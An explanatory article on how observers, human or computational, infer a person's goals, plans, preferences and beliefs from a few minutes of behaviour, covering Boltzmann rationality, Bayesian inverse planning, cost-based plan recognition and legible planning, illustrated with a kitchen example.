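# Inferring a person's plans and preferences from minutes of observed behaviour

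## What an observer has to work out

Inferring plans and preferences from behaviour means watching a person or a program act and working out what they are trying to achieve and why. Psychologists treat this skill as part of theory of mind, the everyday ability to explain what others do by what they believe and want. Computer scientists have built methods for it called goal recognition, inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Economists developed similar methods independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economic models of repeated choice alongside the machine-learning ones and find that the two fields have converged on much the same mathematics. Researchers in all these fields start from a record of what someone did and cannot observe the mental states that produced it.

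A few minutes of ordinary activity are enough to show how hard it is to infer someone's plans and preferences. An observer who has never met Ana watches her in a kitchen for twelve minutes. The observer can see her clearly but hears nothing useful.

| Minutes | What Ana does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Fills the kettle and switches it on |
| 2–4 | Takes milk out of the fridge and stands it on the counter |
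| 4–5 | Puts the milk back without opening it |
| 5–7 | Opens a cupboard, looks through it, closes it |
| 7–9 | Opens a second cupboard, looks through it, takes out a jar of coffee |
| 9–12 | Makes a cup of black coffee and drinks it |

### Goal, plan, preferences, biases, beliefs

Ana's *goal* is the state of affairs she is trying to bring about. It seems to have been coffee, since she ended up with coffee, but at minute three tea with milk would have been a good guess, and she may only have wanted something hot. Her *plan* is the sequence of actions she intends to take to reach the goal. It can be partial (boil water now, decide the rest later), and she can drop it halfway, so her plan at minute three may differ from her plan at minute eight. Her *preferences* extend beyond the episode, so an observer who wants to help her tomorrow needs to know them more than today's goal. They include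 how much she likes coffee compared with tea, and how much she will rummage before she settles for whatever is at the front of the shelf.

A *bias* is a systematic way in which a person's decisions depart from what would be best by their own preferences. If Ana likes her coffee black but still takes the milk out every morning, from a habit she formed when she drank tea, that is a bias. If she took it out once because she was distracted, that is a slip, and the observer should not expect it to happen again tomorrow. Ana takes the milk out once in the twelve minutes observed, which is consistent with either explanation.

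Ana's beliefs are a fifth hidden cause, and they can completely change how an observer interprets everything else. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animated student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building to a parking spot that was out of sight, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although the scene contains no Mexican truck. Similarly, Ana may have wanted tea, believed that the first cupboard held some, and made coffee because it didn't, in which case the recording would end with her second choice. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models seemingly irrational behaviour as sensible action based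 on imperfect memory; someone who has forgotten where the coffee is kept will open the wrong cupboard however well she reasons.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) diagram these causes in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Preferences and beliefs together determine the goal, and the goal produces the path. They also point out that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. They tested their system on simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 destinations, because the experimenter sets each simulated walker's beliefs and desires and can check the system's answers against them. Recordings of real people don't come with such labels, so Ana's observer can't directly check a guess about what she believed without asking her.

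### States, actions and rewards

To quantify this, most methods describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, a formal description of someone making a series of decisions, each of which can affect the situation they face next. A *state* is everything about the world and the agent that affects what happens next, such as where Ana is standing, whether the kettle is full and where the milk is. An *action* is something she can do in a state, and the process specifies how likely each action is to lead to each next state. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't change these probabilities.

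The *reward function*, r(s, a), gives a number for each state and action and so represents her preferences. A cup of coffee might earn 10 and each cupboard search might cost 1. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step she has to wait for it. Coffee worth 10 and five steps away counts for about 5.9 at γ = 0.9, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. At γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.3, and she might not bother with the kettle. An ideal agent makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

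r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value of taking action a in state s, Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever can follow. Searching a cupboard takes a little effort now but can still have a high value because it may lead to coffee.

The framework also applies to much richer settings than Ana's. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) sketch a restaurant head chef's job in these terms, where the state includes staff, ingredients and free burners, and the actions include delegating tasks. They note that sending a cook for two raw eggs furthers both a frittata and a soufflé, just as Ana's kettle serves more than one possible goal.

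A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A trajectory shows only a small part of a policy. Ana's policy covers what she would do if the milk had gone off or the kettle were broken, but her trajectory records a single run through the kitchen in which neither happened. Her *decision procedure* is whatever turns her reward function into her policy, including any errors.

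### Boltzmann rationality

An agent who always took the highest-valued action would be easy to model and unlike anybody. On that assumption, one pointless trip to the fridge would rule out every goal for which the trip is a waste. The usual remedy is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that an action's probability is proportional to exp(β times its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

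The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose two actions have values 2 and 1. At β = 1 the better one has probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. At β = 3 it has probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³), or 0.95. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of the better action approaches 1. The agent is less likely to choose the worse action when the difference in value is larger. If the values were 5 and 1, the better action would have probability 0.98 even at β = 1. β can only be interpreted relative to the units of reward, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

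Psychology, economics and AI all use the formula, but for different reasons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for an agent who accepts an average reward within some margin of the best. The formula describes the most random way of choosing that meets this condition, so it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. A wider margin means a lower β. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust set it out, the agent always picks the best option, but which option is best depends partly on momentary likes and dislikes that the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. If those hidden influences follow a certain probability distribution, the same formula results. What Ana did with the milk could therefore reflect a mistake or a preference her observer cannot see, and β does not distinguish the two.

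The Boltzmann formula describes limited thinking less well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a perfectly Boltzmann agent must know the exact value of every action before choosing noisily among them. Someone who has not worked out those values cannot choose this way. A close relative of the model, causal entropy maximisation, can be partly defended. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices spread out, and according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this reward roughly captures how people with limited powers presumably avoid strategies that one slip would ruin. The Boltzmann model still accounts only for non-systematic errors, so it fits Ana's slip much better than her habit. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the model to infer goals, acknowledges this limit.

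### Bayes' rule

The observer now has to run the formula backwards. The *prior* is the probability the observer gives each goal before watching. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if that were the goal, and Boltzmann rationality supplies it. The *posterior* is the probability of each goal after watching. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

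The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the observer divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose Ana is making either tea or coffee, and the observer initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Filling the kettle suits both equally, so it doesn't change these probabilities. If her goal is tea, taking out the milk has value 2 and leaving it has value 1; if her goal is coffee, the values are swapped. When Ana takes out the milk, the probability of tea rises to 0.73 at β = 1 and to 0.95 at β = 3. If the observer already knows that she makes coffee four mornings in five, the probability of tea starts at 0.2 instead, and rises to 0.40 at β = 1 and to 0.83 at β = 3.

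An observer who takes Ana for a more careful chooser than she is will infer far too much about her preferences from one carton of milk. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when inferring a reward function, and that estimating β from the data helps to avoid this. Yet researchers commonly treat β as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this practice in standard methods for training language models on people's comparisons between outputs, where β represents the overall noisiness of human judgement.

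The observer can use the same rule to infer a reward function, a belief, a bias or a combination of them instead of a goal, provided they can compute how likely the actions would be under each candidate. With many candidates, the exact calculation soon becomes too large, so researchers approximate it.

### What minutes contain that seconds do not

Land, Mennie and Rusted filmed three people making tea in a small university kitchen for *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (1999). Making the tea took about four minutes and 40 to 50 separate acts, and acts that involved no waiting lasted 3.3 seconds on average. In three seconds, an observer might see only a hand taking the lid off a kettle. Over four minutes, the observer can work out that removing the lid is part of filling the kettle, which is part of putting the kettle on, which is part of making tea. The observer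 has to infer these intermediate aims, called *subgoals*, because Land and colleagues found nothing in the eye or hand movements that marked where the larger units began and ended.

The tea-makers also had to search, because the experimenters had moved things since the tea-makers' one earlier visit. Half a minute into the task, as one tea-maker was putting the lid back on the full kettle, somebody remarked that the tea was for one person, not an army. The tea-maker turned, looked back at the water and began taking the lid off again. An observer watching without sound would see no cause for the change.

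Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a similar puzzle, in which a woman stops in the street and runs back the way she came. She might be erratic, she might have changed her mind about where to go, or she might have finished an errand that nobody noticed. What Ana did with the milk has the same three possible explanations. She may have acted at random, given up a plan to make tea, or completed a subgoal, if she only wanted to read the date on the carton.

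Over several minutes, people also plan only part of the way, act, and plan again when they reach the end of the plan or meet something unexpected. Ana may have gone to the second cupboard simply because she had planned only as far as the first. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) object that models with noise only in the choice of action leave out the difficulty of planning.

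Even Ana's slowness is ambiguous, because a long search may mean that she badly wants coffee or that she is thinking about something else. She took twelve minutes, about three times as long as the tea-makers and nearly four times the 184-second average for making a cup of tea in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* (Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues, 2025). Participants in that study counted backwards while they worked. Those counting in threes took longer and looked more at irrelevant objects than those counting in ones. They also seemed to search longer for the milk, though the paper warns that this comparison had little statistical power.

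"Minutes" is a label for this kind of behaviour and has no technical boundary. *Looking Back to the Future* (MacKenzie, 2026) reproduces a time scale by the cognitive scientist Allen Newell, in which single operations take about a second, small unit tasks about ten seconds, and whole tasks minutes to hours. Many studies count steps instead of measuring time, and the count depends on how finely someone divides the record. At 3.3 seconds per act, twelve minutes contains about 200 acts, while a coarser description of Ana's morning has six entries. The episode needs to be long enough for subgoals, searching, backtracking and replanning. Twelve minutes is usually too short for a daily habit to repeat itself, though longer observation has its own problems.

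### An assumption that may be wrong

Most methods in this field assume how wants produce actions, work out what each candidate set of wants would lead the agent to do, and favour the candidates that fit the recording. The assumption includes β, but Jeon and colleagues point out that the observer must also assume which options the person was choosing from, and that a wrong guess about them can spoil the inference. For example, if the observer wrongly assumes there was tea in the cupboard, Ana will seem to have turned it down.

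Steinhardt and Evans, writing about inverse reinforcement learning, give examples of observers inferring the wrong preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know all the relevant facts concludes that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password and has to reset it, the observer infers that they want to reset passwords.

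Forgetting is one of many regular departures from ideal choice, but inverse reinforcement learning has usually allowed only for optimal behaviour plus noise, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain people's behaviour even when their rewards are known, observers cannot use it to infer the right rewards from that behaviour. In the experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, a noisy model with a fitted β approximated many known biases well enough to improve the estimated rewards. Still, a low β can represent that Ana often errs, but not that she always errs towards the milk. More recordings would not necessarily help, because different pairings of preferences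 and biases can produce exactly the same behaviour.

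## Recognising a goal from the plans it would call for

To apply Bayes' rule to Ana's actions, an observer needs to know how well each action serves each goal. For example, filling a kettle is a sensible first step in making tea but an odd one in making porridge. Early researchers gave their programs this knowledge as a collection of ready-made plans. Later researchers gave their programs a *planner*, a search algorithm that works out a plan for any goal from a description of what each action does. The observer can use the planner to work out what someone pursuing each goal would probably have done and compare that with what Ana did.

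### Libraries of known plans

An observer can infer a person's goal by matching their actions to a *plan library*, a collection of recipes with one or more for each goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 paper by Kautz and Allen as the model for this approach. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) describes such libraries as AND/OR graphs. An OR node offers alternatives, and an AND node lists parts that must all happen. In a library for Ana's kitchen, "make a hot drink" would be an OR node leading to tea and coffee, and "make tea" would be an AND node leading to boiling water, fetching a teabag and fetching milk. When Ana fills the kettle, the observer keeps tea and coffee as possible goals and drops scrambled eggs. If the library's only coffee recipe is for black coffee, the observer drops coffee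 too when she takes out the milk.

The first problem comes at minute four, when Ana puts the milk back unopened, because no recipe includes that step. The observer can ignore it or add an entry for people who take out milk and then decide not to use it. If the kettle breaks and Ana boils water in a saucepan, the library needs another entry. Probabilistic libraries, which record how often people take each action for each goal, can handle some of this variety. But as Baker and colleagues point out, someone must supply those frequencies in advance or estimate them from a large set of recordings. The frequencies also describe one environment, so an observer who records a hundred people making tea with a kettle learns little about how they would make it without one.

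### Comparing the cheapest plans

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a description of the actions themselves. The description lists facts that can be true or false, such as "the kettle is full", and gives each action's cost, the facts it requires and the facts it changes. For example, switching on the kettle requires a full kettle and produces hot water. A planner can search this description for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal, even if nobody has written a plan for it. The observer still has to supply a list of candidate goals.

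In the 2009 version, the observer keeps a goal only if one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the observed order, possibly with other actions in between. In one example, an agent is stacking six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and the lowest-cost plan for each word costs 14. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T from the table. Any plan for "year" or "yeast" that includes these moves costs more than 14, but a plan for "tray" can include them and still cost 14, so "tray" is the only goal left.

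This filter has no tolerance for waste. Ana's trip to the fridge and back would eliminate black coffee, which is what she actually made. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, illustrate the problem with an agent wandering across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals. Its path fits no cheapest plan for any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. Their revised method, published in 2010, ranks the goals instead. For each goal, the observer takes four steps:

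1. Run the planner to find the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in order.
2. Run it again to find the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and does not include them in that order.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first to get the cost difference D.
4. Convert D into a likelihood, the probability of seeing these actions if this were the goal.

The conversion applies Boltzmann rationality to whole plans. The probability that the agent complies with the observations is proportional to exp(−β × cost with them), and the probability that the agent does something else is proportional to exp(−β × cost without them). These two probabilities must add up to 1, and dividing each by their sum gives:

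P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

If the observed actions are on the most efficient route to the goal and avoiding them would mean taking a much less efficient one, D is negative and the likelihood is close to 1. If they are a detour, D is positive and the likelihood is close to 0.

Suppose that Ana has just filled the kettle and switched it on, and that she is making either tea or porridge. Tea costs 6 units of effort with the kettle and 8 if she boils the water in a saucepan. Porridge costs 7 in a pan of milk, and boiling a kettle she has no use for adds 3. With β = 1 and equal priors, the observer gets:

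| Goal | Cost with the kettle | Cost without it | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Porridge | 10 | 7 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The planner needs no changes. Ramírez and Geffner add a bookkeeping fact for each observed action, which becomes true only if the agent takes that action after the previous observed ones. The observer then adds the last of these facts to the goal to find a plan that complies with the observations, or adds its negation to find one that doesn't.

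Suppose Ana might instead be making packet soup, and heating the water in a microwave would take her exactly as much effort as using the kettle. Someone making soup might well have used the microwave, so seeing her use the kettle should favour tea. Measuring only how much effort the observed actions add to each goal would miss this, because the kettle adds none to either. The comparison with plans that avoid the kettle captures it. D is 0 for soup, which gives a likelihood of 0.5, against 0.88 for tea.

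The formula also ignores how many plans there are, a simplification Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. It compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and the observations fit one of them, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, where counting the plans would give 0.25. The same problem arises when Ana fetches the milk. Someone making tea could have done equally well by fetching the milk before boiling the kettle, which wouldn't match the observed sequence. D for tea therefore rises from −2 to 0, and the probability of tea falls from 0.95 to 0.91, even though fetching milk shouldn't favour either tea or porridge, since both need it.

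Despite the shortcut, the method did well in tests. One of the six test domains was a kitchen with three possible goals and plans of about 11 actions. The program was given 10% to 100% of the actions in a hidden plan, which was deliberately not the most efficient one. The true goal was among those ranked most likely in 88% of cases when the program was given a tenth of the actions, in 93% when it was given three tenths, and in every case when it was given half or more. Other goals sometimes tied with the true one, and even when the program was given the whole plan, an average of 1.47 of the three goals shared first place.

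Accurate plan costs mattered most in a domain where the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the method always ranked the true word among the most likely. With a fast planner that accepted the first plan it found, it did so only 73% of the time, even when given every action. Those runs took about 53 seconds on average, against 35 minutes for the optimal planner on the hardware of the time. A program generated the behaviour in all these tests, so they show that the calculation can recover a goal when the agent roughly fits the assumptions, but not how well people fit them.

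### Scoring one action at a time

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum were asking how people recognise goals, and their answer also relies on planning. They proposed that an observer imagines how a roughly rational agent would pursue each goal and then reasons backwards from what the agent did. This is Bayesian *inverse planning*. It differs from the cost-difference method in scoring every action separately, given the state in which the agent took it:

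P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

Each factor after the prior comes from the Boltzmann formula. To compute it, the observer needs the value of every available action in every state the agent passes through, so it must solve the agent's planning problem separately for each goal. In the maze versions, the agent receives a penalty for each move, depending on the move's length, and for standing still, until it reaches the goal. These penalties are not discounted over time, so the agent prefers short routes.

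The simplest version assumes a single fixed goal, so it must treat every detour as noise. This can badly mislead the observer. After Ana takes out the milk, the probability that she wants tea is 0.95 if β = 3 and tea and coffee started out equally likely. Then she puts the milk back. Suppose putting it back has value 2 and the alternative has value 1 if she wants coffee, with the values swapped if she wants tea. The evidence from the two actions cancels exactly, and the probability of tea returns to 0.5.

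Most people would say that Ana had changed her mind. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) allows for this by giving the agent a small probability q (γ in the paper) of switching goals at each step. With k possible goals, the agent keeps its current goal with probability 1 − q and moves to each of the others with probability q/(k − 1). The observer applies these switching probabilities before scoring each new action. If q = 0.1, the probability of tea falls from 0.95 to 0.86 before Ana touches the carton again, and when she puts it back, the probability of coffee rises to 0.76. The observer can now explain both actions by inferring that Ana probably wanted tea at first and probably switched to coffee later.

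A detour can also serve a subgoal, such as reading the date on the carton, and the 2009 study includes a model that allows for this. The risk is that a long enough list of subgoals can explain any path. Bayes' rule limits this risk because goals with subgoals far outnumber goals without them, so each one starts with a low prior probability. It becomes the more probable explanation only if the path would be very unlikely under the simpler goal.

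An early experiment in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) shows how much evidence this takes. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from different starting points. In one condition, the mouse always ran to the same unmarked spot first. After one run, which is all Ana's observer has, people still expected the mouse to take the direct route next time. With each further run, they became more confident that it would go through the spot.

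### Testing inverse planning in mazes

Baker and colleagues compared the fixed-goal, changing-goal and subgoal models with people's judgements in three experiments. They also tested a simple rule that ignores the earlier path and picks whichever goal the agent has just moved towards. Participants watched a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, move through a grid 17 squares wide. In the first experiment, the animation paused after 3 to 16 steps and participants rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, they saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting point.

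The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Task | Participants | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

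In the first experiment, the rule that uses only the latest move does almost as well as the best model, because on most paths the latest move points towards the same goal as the earlier ones. The difference comes from a few cases. In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the alien and goals A and B. If the alien walked around the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B even when its latest steps suited both equally, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning makes the same inference from the route the alien didn't take, which the latest-move rule can't do.

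No single model fit people's judgments best in every task. People seemed to assume changing goals when they judged what the alien wanted at a given moment, and subgoals when they had seen it make the same detour repeatedly. An observer therefore has to choose which kinds of goal to consider, as well as which particular goals. The assumed level of noise also varied. The changing-goal model fit best with β = 2 in the first experiment and β = 0.5 in the second, where the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that those instructions may have led people to assume a noisier agent, though the second task may also have been harder.

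These correlations measure how well the models predict observers' judgements, which might be wrong. The results are good evidence that people reason roughly like this about short paths on a grid, but much weaker evidence about whether such reasoning would find the true goal of a person in a kitchen.

### When the agent is looking for something

In the maze models, the agent knows the whole layout. Baker and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general scheme. In that scheme, what an agent can see and its general knowledge determine its beliefs, and its beliefs and goals produce its actions, so the observer has to score combinations of a goal and a belief.

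In the food-truck experiment that Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published in 2017, a student walks around a building, sees a Lebanese truck and turns back. The walk takes effort, so it makes sense only if the student hoped to find something better than Korean food there. Turning back rules out Lebanese food, which leaves Mexican. An observer who assumed that the student already knew what was behind the building would have to attribute the whole walk to noise.

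Ana's cupboards pose a similar problem. Suppose the observer considers two goals, tea and coffee, and two beliefs, that what she wants is in the first cupboard or that it is in the second. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that she has a 0.9 probability of opening the cupboard she believes is right. Seeing her open the first cupboard then raises the probability that she believed it was the right one from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that she wants tea stays at 0.5, because her choice depends only on where she thinks the item is.

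Ana then takes the coffee from the second cupboard. Someone who wanted coffee would do that with a probability of, say, 0.95. Someone who wanted tea and had found none might settle for coffee half the time. The probability that Ana wanted coffee all along therefore rises only to 0.66. It would have risen much higher if the observer had wrongly assumed that she could have had tea.

In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extended their method to agents who cannot see everything and whose actions have uncertain results. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent has to act on beliefs about the state.) They assume that the agent and the observer share a model of the situation, and that the observer is missing only the agent's goal. In Ana's case, the observer would have to know in advance where she thought the tea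 was.

### Hands, collisions and company

The dot in the maze has no body and no companions. Three studies from 2026 add bodies and companions, and each compares a model with human judgements. The behaviour is richer because the actions involve more, but the episodes are still short, with none lasting several minutes.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes GenEA, a model of people rearranging blocks. GenEA plans on three levels. It chooses an action, such as picking up the red block with the left hand, works out a path for the hand with some error in where the hand ends up, and simulates what gravity then does to the blocks. A plan's probability falls exponentially with the kinetic energy of its movements, as in the Boltzmann formula. A plan can need less energy if gravity moves some of the blocks. In one example, the agent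 removes the red block and the blocks resting on it drop into their final positions, so two one-handed actions complete the task.

Sixty participants either saw one action and chose which of two final structures the agent was building, or saw the final structure and chose which of two actions the agent had taken first. GenEA's ratings of the options correlated with their choices at 0.88. In a second experiment, another 60 people judged whether an agent would have used one hand or both to get from one arrangement to another, and the correlation was 0.93. Without the simulated physics, the model fitted people's judgements significantly less well in both experiments. Participants also tended to answer more slowly when GenEA's ratings of the two options were closer (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59), which is some evidence that the model's process resembles people's. A third group of 60 rated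 the difficulty of obstacle courses, and their ratings correlated with GenEA's at 0.91. Like GenEA, they rated courses with wooden platforms as harder than otherwise identical courses with stone ones, presumably because lighter platforms topple more easily.

The goal questions in this study were fairly easy in one respect, because participants and the model had only two options. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 possible goals in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They generated animations in which two shapes push objects, get in each other's way or cooperate, and asked 200 people what each shape was trying to do and whether the two were friendly, neutral or hostile. Their model, SIMPLE, proposes goals, relationships and physical strengths, then simulates the resulting movements. It favours the proposals whose simulated paths are close to the observed ones.

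Since each shape had an assigned goal, Ying and colleagues could also check whether the answers were right. People identified the goal 78% of the time and the relationship 89% of the time. SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth, where the shapes wanted to take the same object to different places, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals and people identified 76%. It often mistook this rivalry for one shape trying to thwart the other. Once two agents are pulling on the same object, their movements reveal little about where each wants to take it, so the most useful evidence comes from before they make contact. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while all the alternatives scored below 0.6. People agreed more closely with each other, with the average goal judgements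 of two halves of the group correlating at 0.92.

The human error rate matters for the other studies too. Observers largely agreed with each other but were still wrong about more than a fifth of the goals, so a system that reproduced human judgement perfectly would be wrong just as often.

Both studies also tested a general-purpose model that reads images and text, and found that it matched people less well than inverse planning did. The models, ChatGPT 5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

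Other people affect what an action costs. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a social cost to the usual physical effort. If two people bite from the same burrito, they save themselves the trouble of finding a knife, but the contact is uncomfortable unless they are close. The model sets

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)ᵐ

where risk measures how much the action exposes each person to the other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and the exponent m controls how quickly closeness removes the discomfort. The observer can then explain a shared burrito by hunger, by the lack of a knife or by a close relationship, and evidence for one of these weakens the case for the others.

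In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories about pairs and reported what they believed before and after learning what the pair did. Their answers showed this trade-off. Participants took sharing the burrito as stronger evidence of hunger when the pair had a formal relationship, and as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get. The full model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's changes of belief, both in the food experiments and in stories about things like borrowed hairbrushes and shared secrets. A version of the model that left out discomfort could not reproduce the effects of relationships.

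The correlation of 0.99 is higher than it would be for individual judgements, because Chen and colleagues averaged over participants and scenarios before comparing. The participants also got the relevant facts in writing, and the food stories were set in American cultural contexts. An observer who saw a visitor in Ana's kitchen drink from her cup would first have to notice whether another clean cup was within reach, and know how people there feel about sharing one. The study used a language model to find out what else the people in a story might have done, an approach that also helps when nobody has listed the possible goals.

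### Acting so that others can tell

An agent who knows that someone is watching can choose actions that reveal the goal early. Ana could take out the coffee jar before she fills the kettle. This order would take no more work, and the observer would recognise her goal in the first minute instead of the ninth. Roboticists call such behaviour *legible*. It differs from efficient behaviour because the most efficient route to one goal often begins the same way as the most efficient route to another.

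Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, build legible plans by running goal recognition inside the agent's planning. The agent generates up to 200 different plans for its goal. For each plan, it simulates an observer who sees the first action, then the first two, and so on, and records how close the observer's probabilities come to certainty about the true goal. It averages these scores over the plan, subtracts a penalty for the plan's cost, and picks the best plan.

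In Persiani and Hellström's kitchen domain, where efficient plans averaged about 11 actions, the most legible plans scored 1.43 times as high on legibility as the efficient ones and were 1.26 times as long. A small penalty for inefficiency reduced these ratios to 1.16 and 1.11, and a larger one removed the difference. In a block-stacking domain, plans without the penalty grew to six times the efficient length, partly because the agent could keep repeating revealing actions. In another domain, with full observation, no plan was more legible than the efficient one. The observers were simulated, so these figures measure legibility to a goal-recognition program. For evidence about people, Persiani and Hellström cite earlier work by Dragan and colleagues, in which people found a robot arm easier to interpret and worked with it more smoothly when it exaggerated its path away from the wrong object.

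The agent also has to consider what the observer knows. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander sees a map without the obstacles the robot has found. A sensible detour around rubble would look to the commander like a change of destination, so the robot drives over some of the rubble to keep its goal clear. Similarly, if Ana knows that the jar is in the second cupboard and her observer doesn't, the observer can't tell from her going straight there that she wants the jar until she opens the door.

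An agent can also use this calculation to mislead, by choosing the plan that leaves the observer most uncertain or points to the wrong goal. Ordinary goal recognition assumes that Ana is doing neither. If she takes the milk out to make an observer think she is having tea, the standard formulas will still raise the probability of tea.

### A list of goals and a competent agent

Both cost-based recognition and inverse planning divide the probability among the goals on a list. If the true goal is missing, all the probability goes to the others, and the result can look confident with no sign of the omission. The observer who compared tea with porridge was 95% sure of tea. Coffee uses the kettle just as tea does, so its D is also −2. If the observer adds coffee to the list with an equal prior, the probability of tea falls from 0.95 to 0.49, even though Ana has done nothing new.

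In the experiments, the researchers supply the list of possible goals by marking them on the screen, offering two block structures or fixing a list of 36. In an ordinary kitchen, the list has to come from someone who knows what people do there, or from a program that suggests possible goals, such as a language model. A longer list requires more planning, because the planner has to solve at least one problem for every goal, and the extra goals may include several that fit the same actions equally well.

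The agent must also plan well. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, D compares the lowest-cost plans that a good planner can find, so it describes Ana only if she would have found roughly the same ones. Inverse planning allows for slips through β but treats them as independent, whereas real mistakes often come in sequences. If Ana forgets that the coffee has moved, she will walk to the wrong cupboard, open it and search it, all of which follow sensibly from the same error. Rosa and colleagues note that later work has extended cost-based recognition to irrational agents. The basic versions of both methods still cannot represent a plan that Ana has only half worked out, or one that was bound to fail.

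## Inferring goals when the person plans imperfectly

When Ana has only partly worked out a plan, she can head the wrong way for some time before she notices. If the observer assumes that all her mistakes are random slips, a more detailed record can make such a detour harder to interpret.

In the coarse record of Ana's morning, taking out the milk is a single action. At the pace of Land's tea-makers, it is about six: she walks to the fridge, opens it, lifts out the carton, shuts the door, walks back and puts the carton down. Suppose she wants black coffee, and each of these actions is worth 1 less to her than the best alternative. At β = 1, each has a probability of 0.27, so the probability of all six is about 1 in 2,600. This account treats the trip as six separate mistakes, although a single mistake at the start, planning as if the drink needed milk, would explain all of them.

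The formula also makes the observer slow to recover from a wrong inference. Suppose each act suits tea as much as it counts against coffee, and so multiplies the odds of tea by 2.7. Once the carton is on the counter, the odds are about 400 to 1. Putting the milk away takes another six acts, each dividing the odds by 2.7. Halfway through, when Ana is at the open fridge with the unopened carton in her hand, the observer is still 95% sure that she wants tea. Letting the modelled agent switch goals helps if Ana changed her mind, but not if she wanted coffee throughout and planned badly.

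Dead ends, where the goal can no longer be reached, cause a different problem. Someone who has locked themselves out may still want to get back in, but no action is better than any other for achieving that. Their actions therefore provide no further evidence under the Boltzmann formula, and cost-based recognition has no plan whose cost it can compute.

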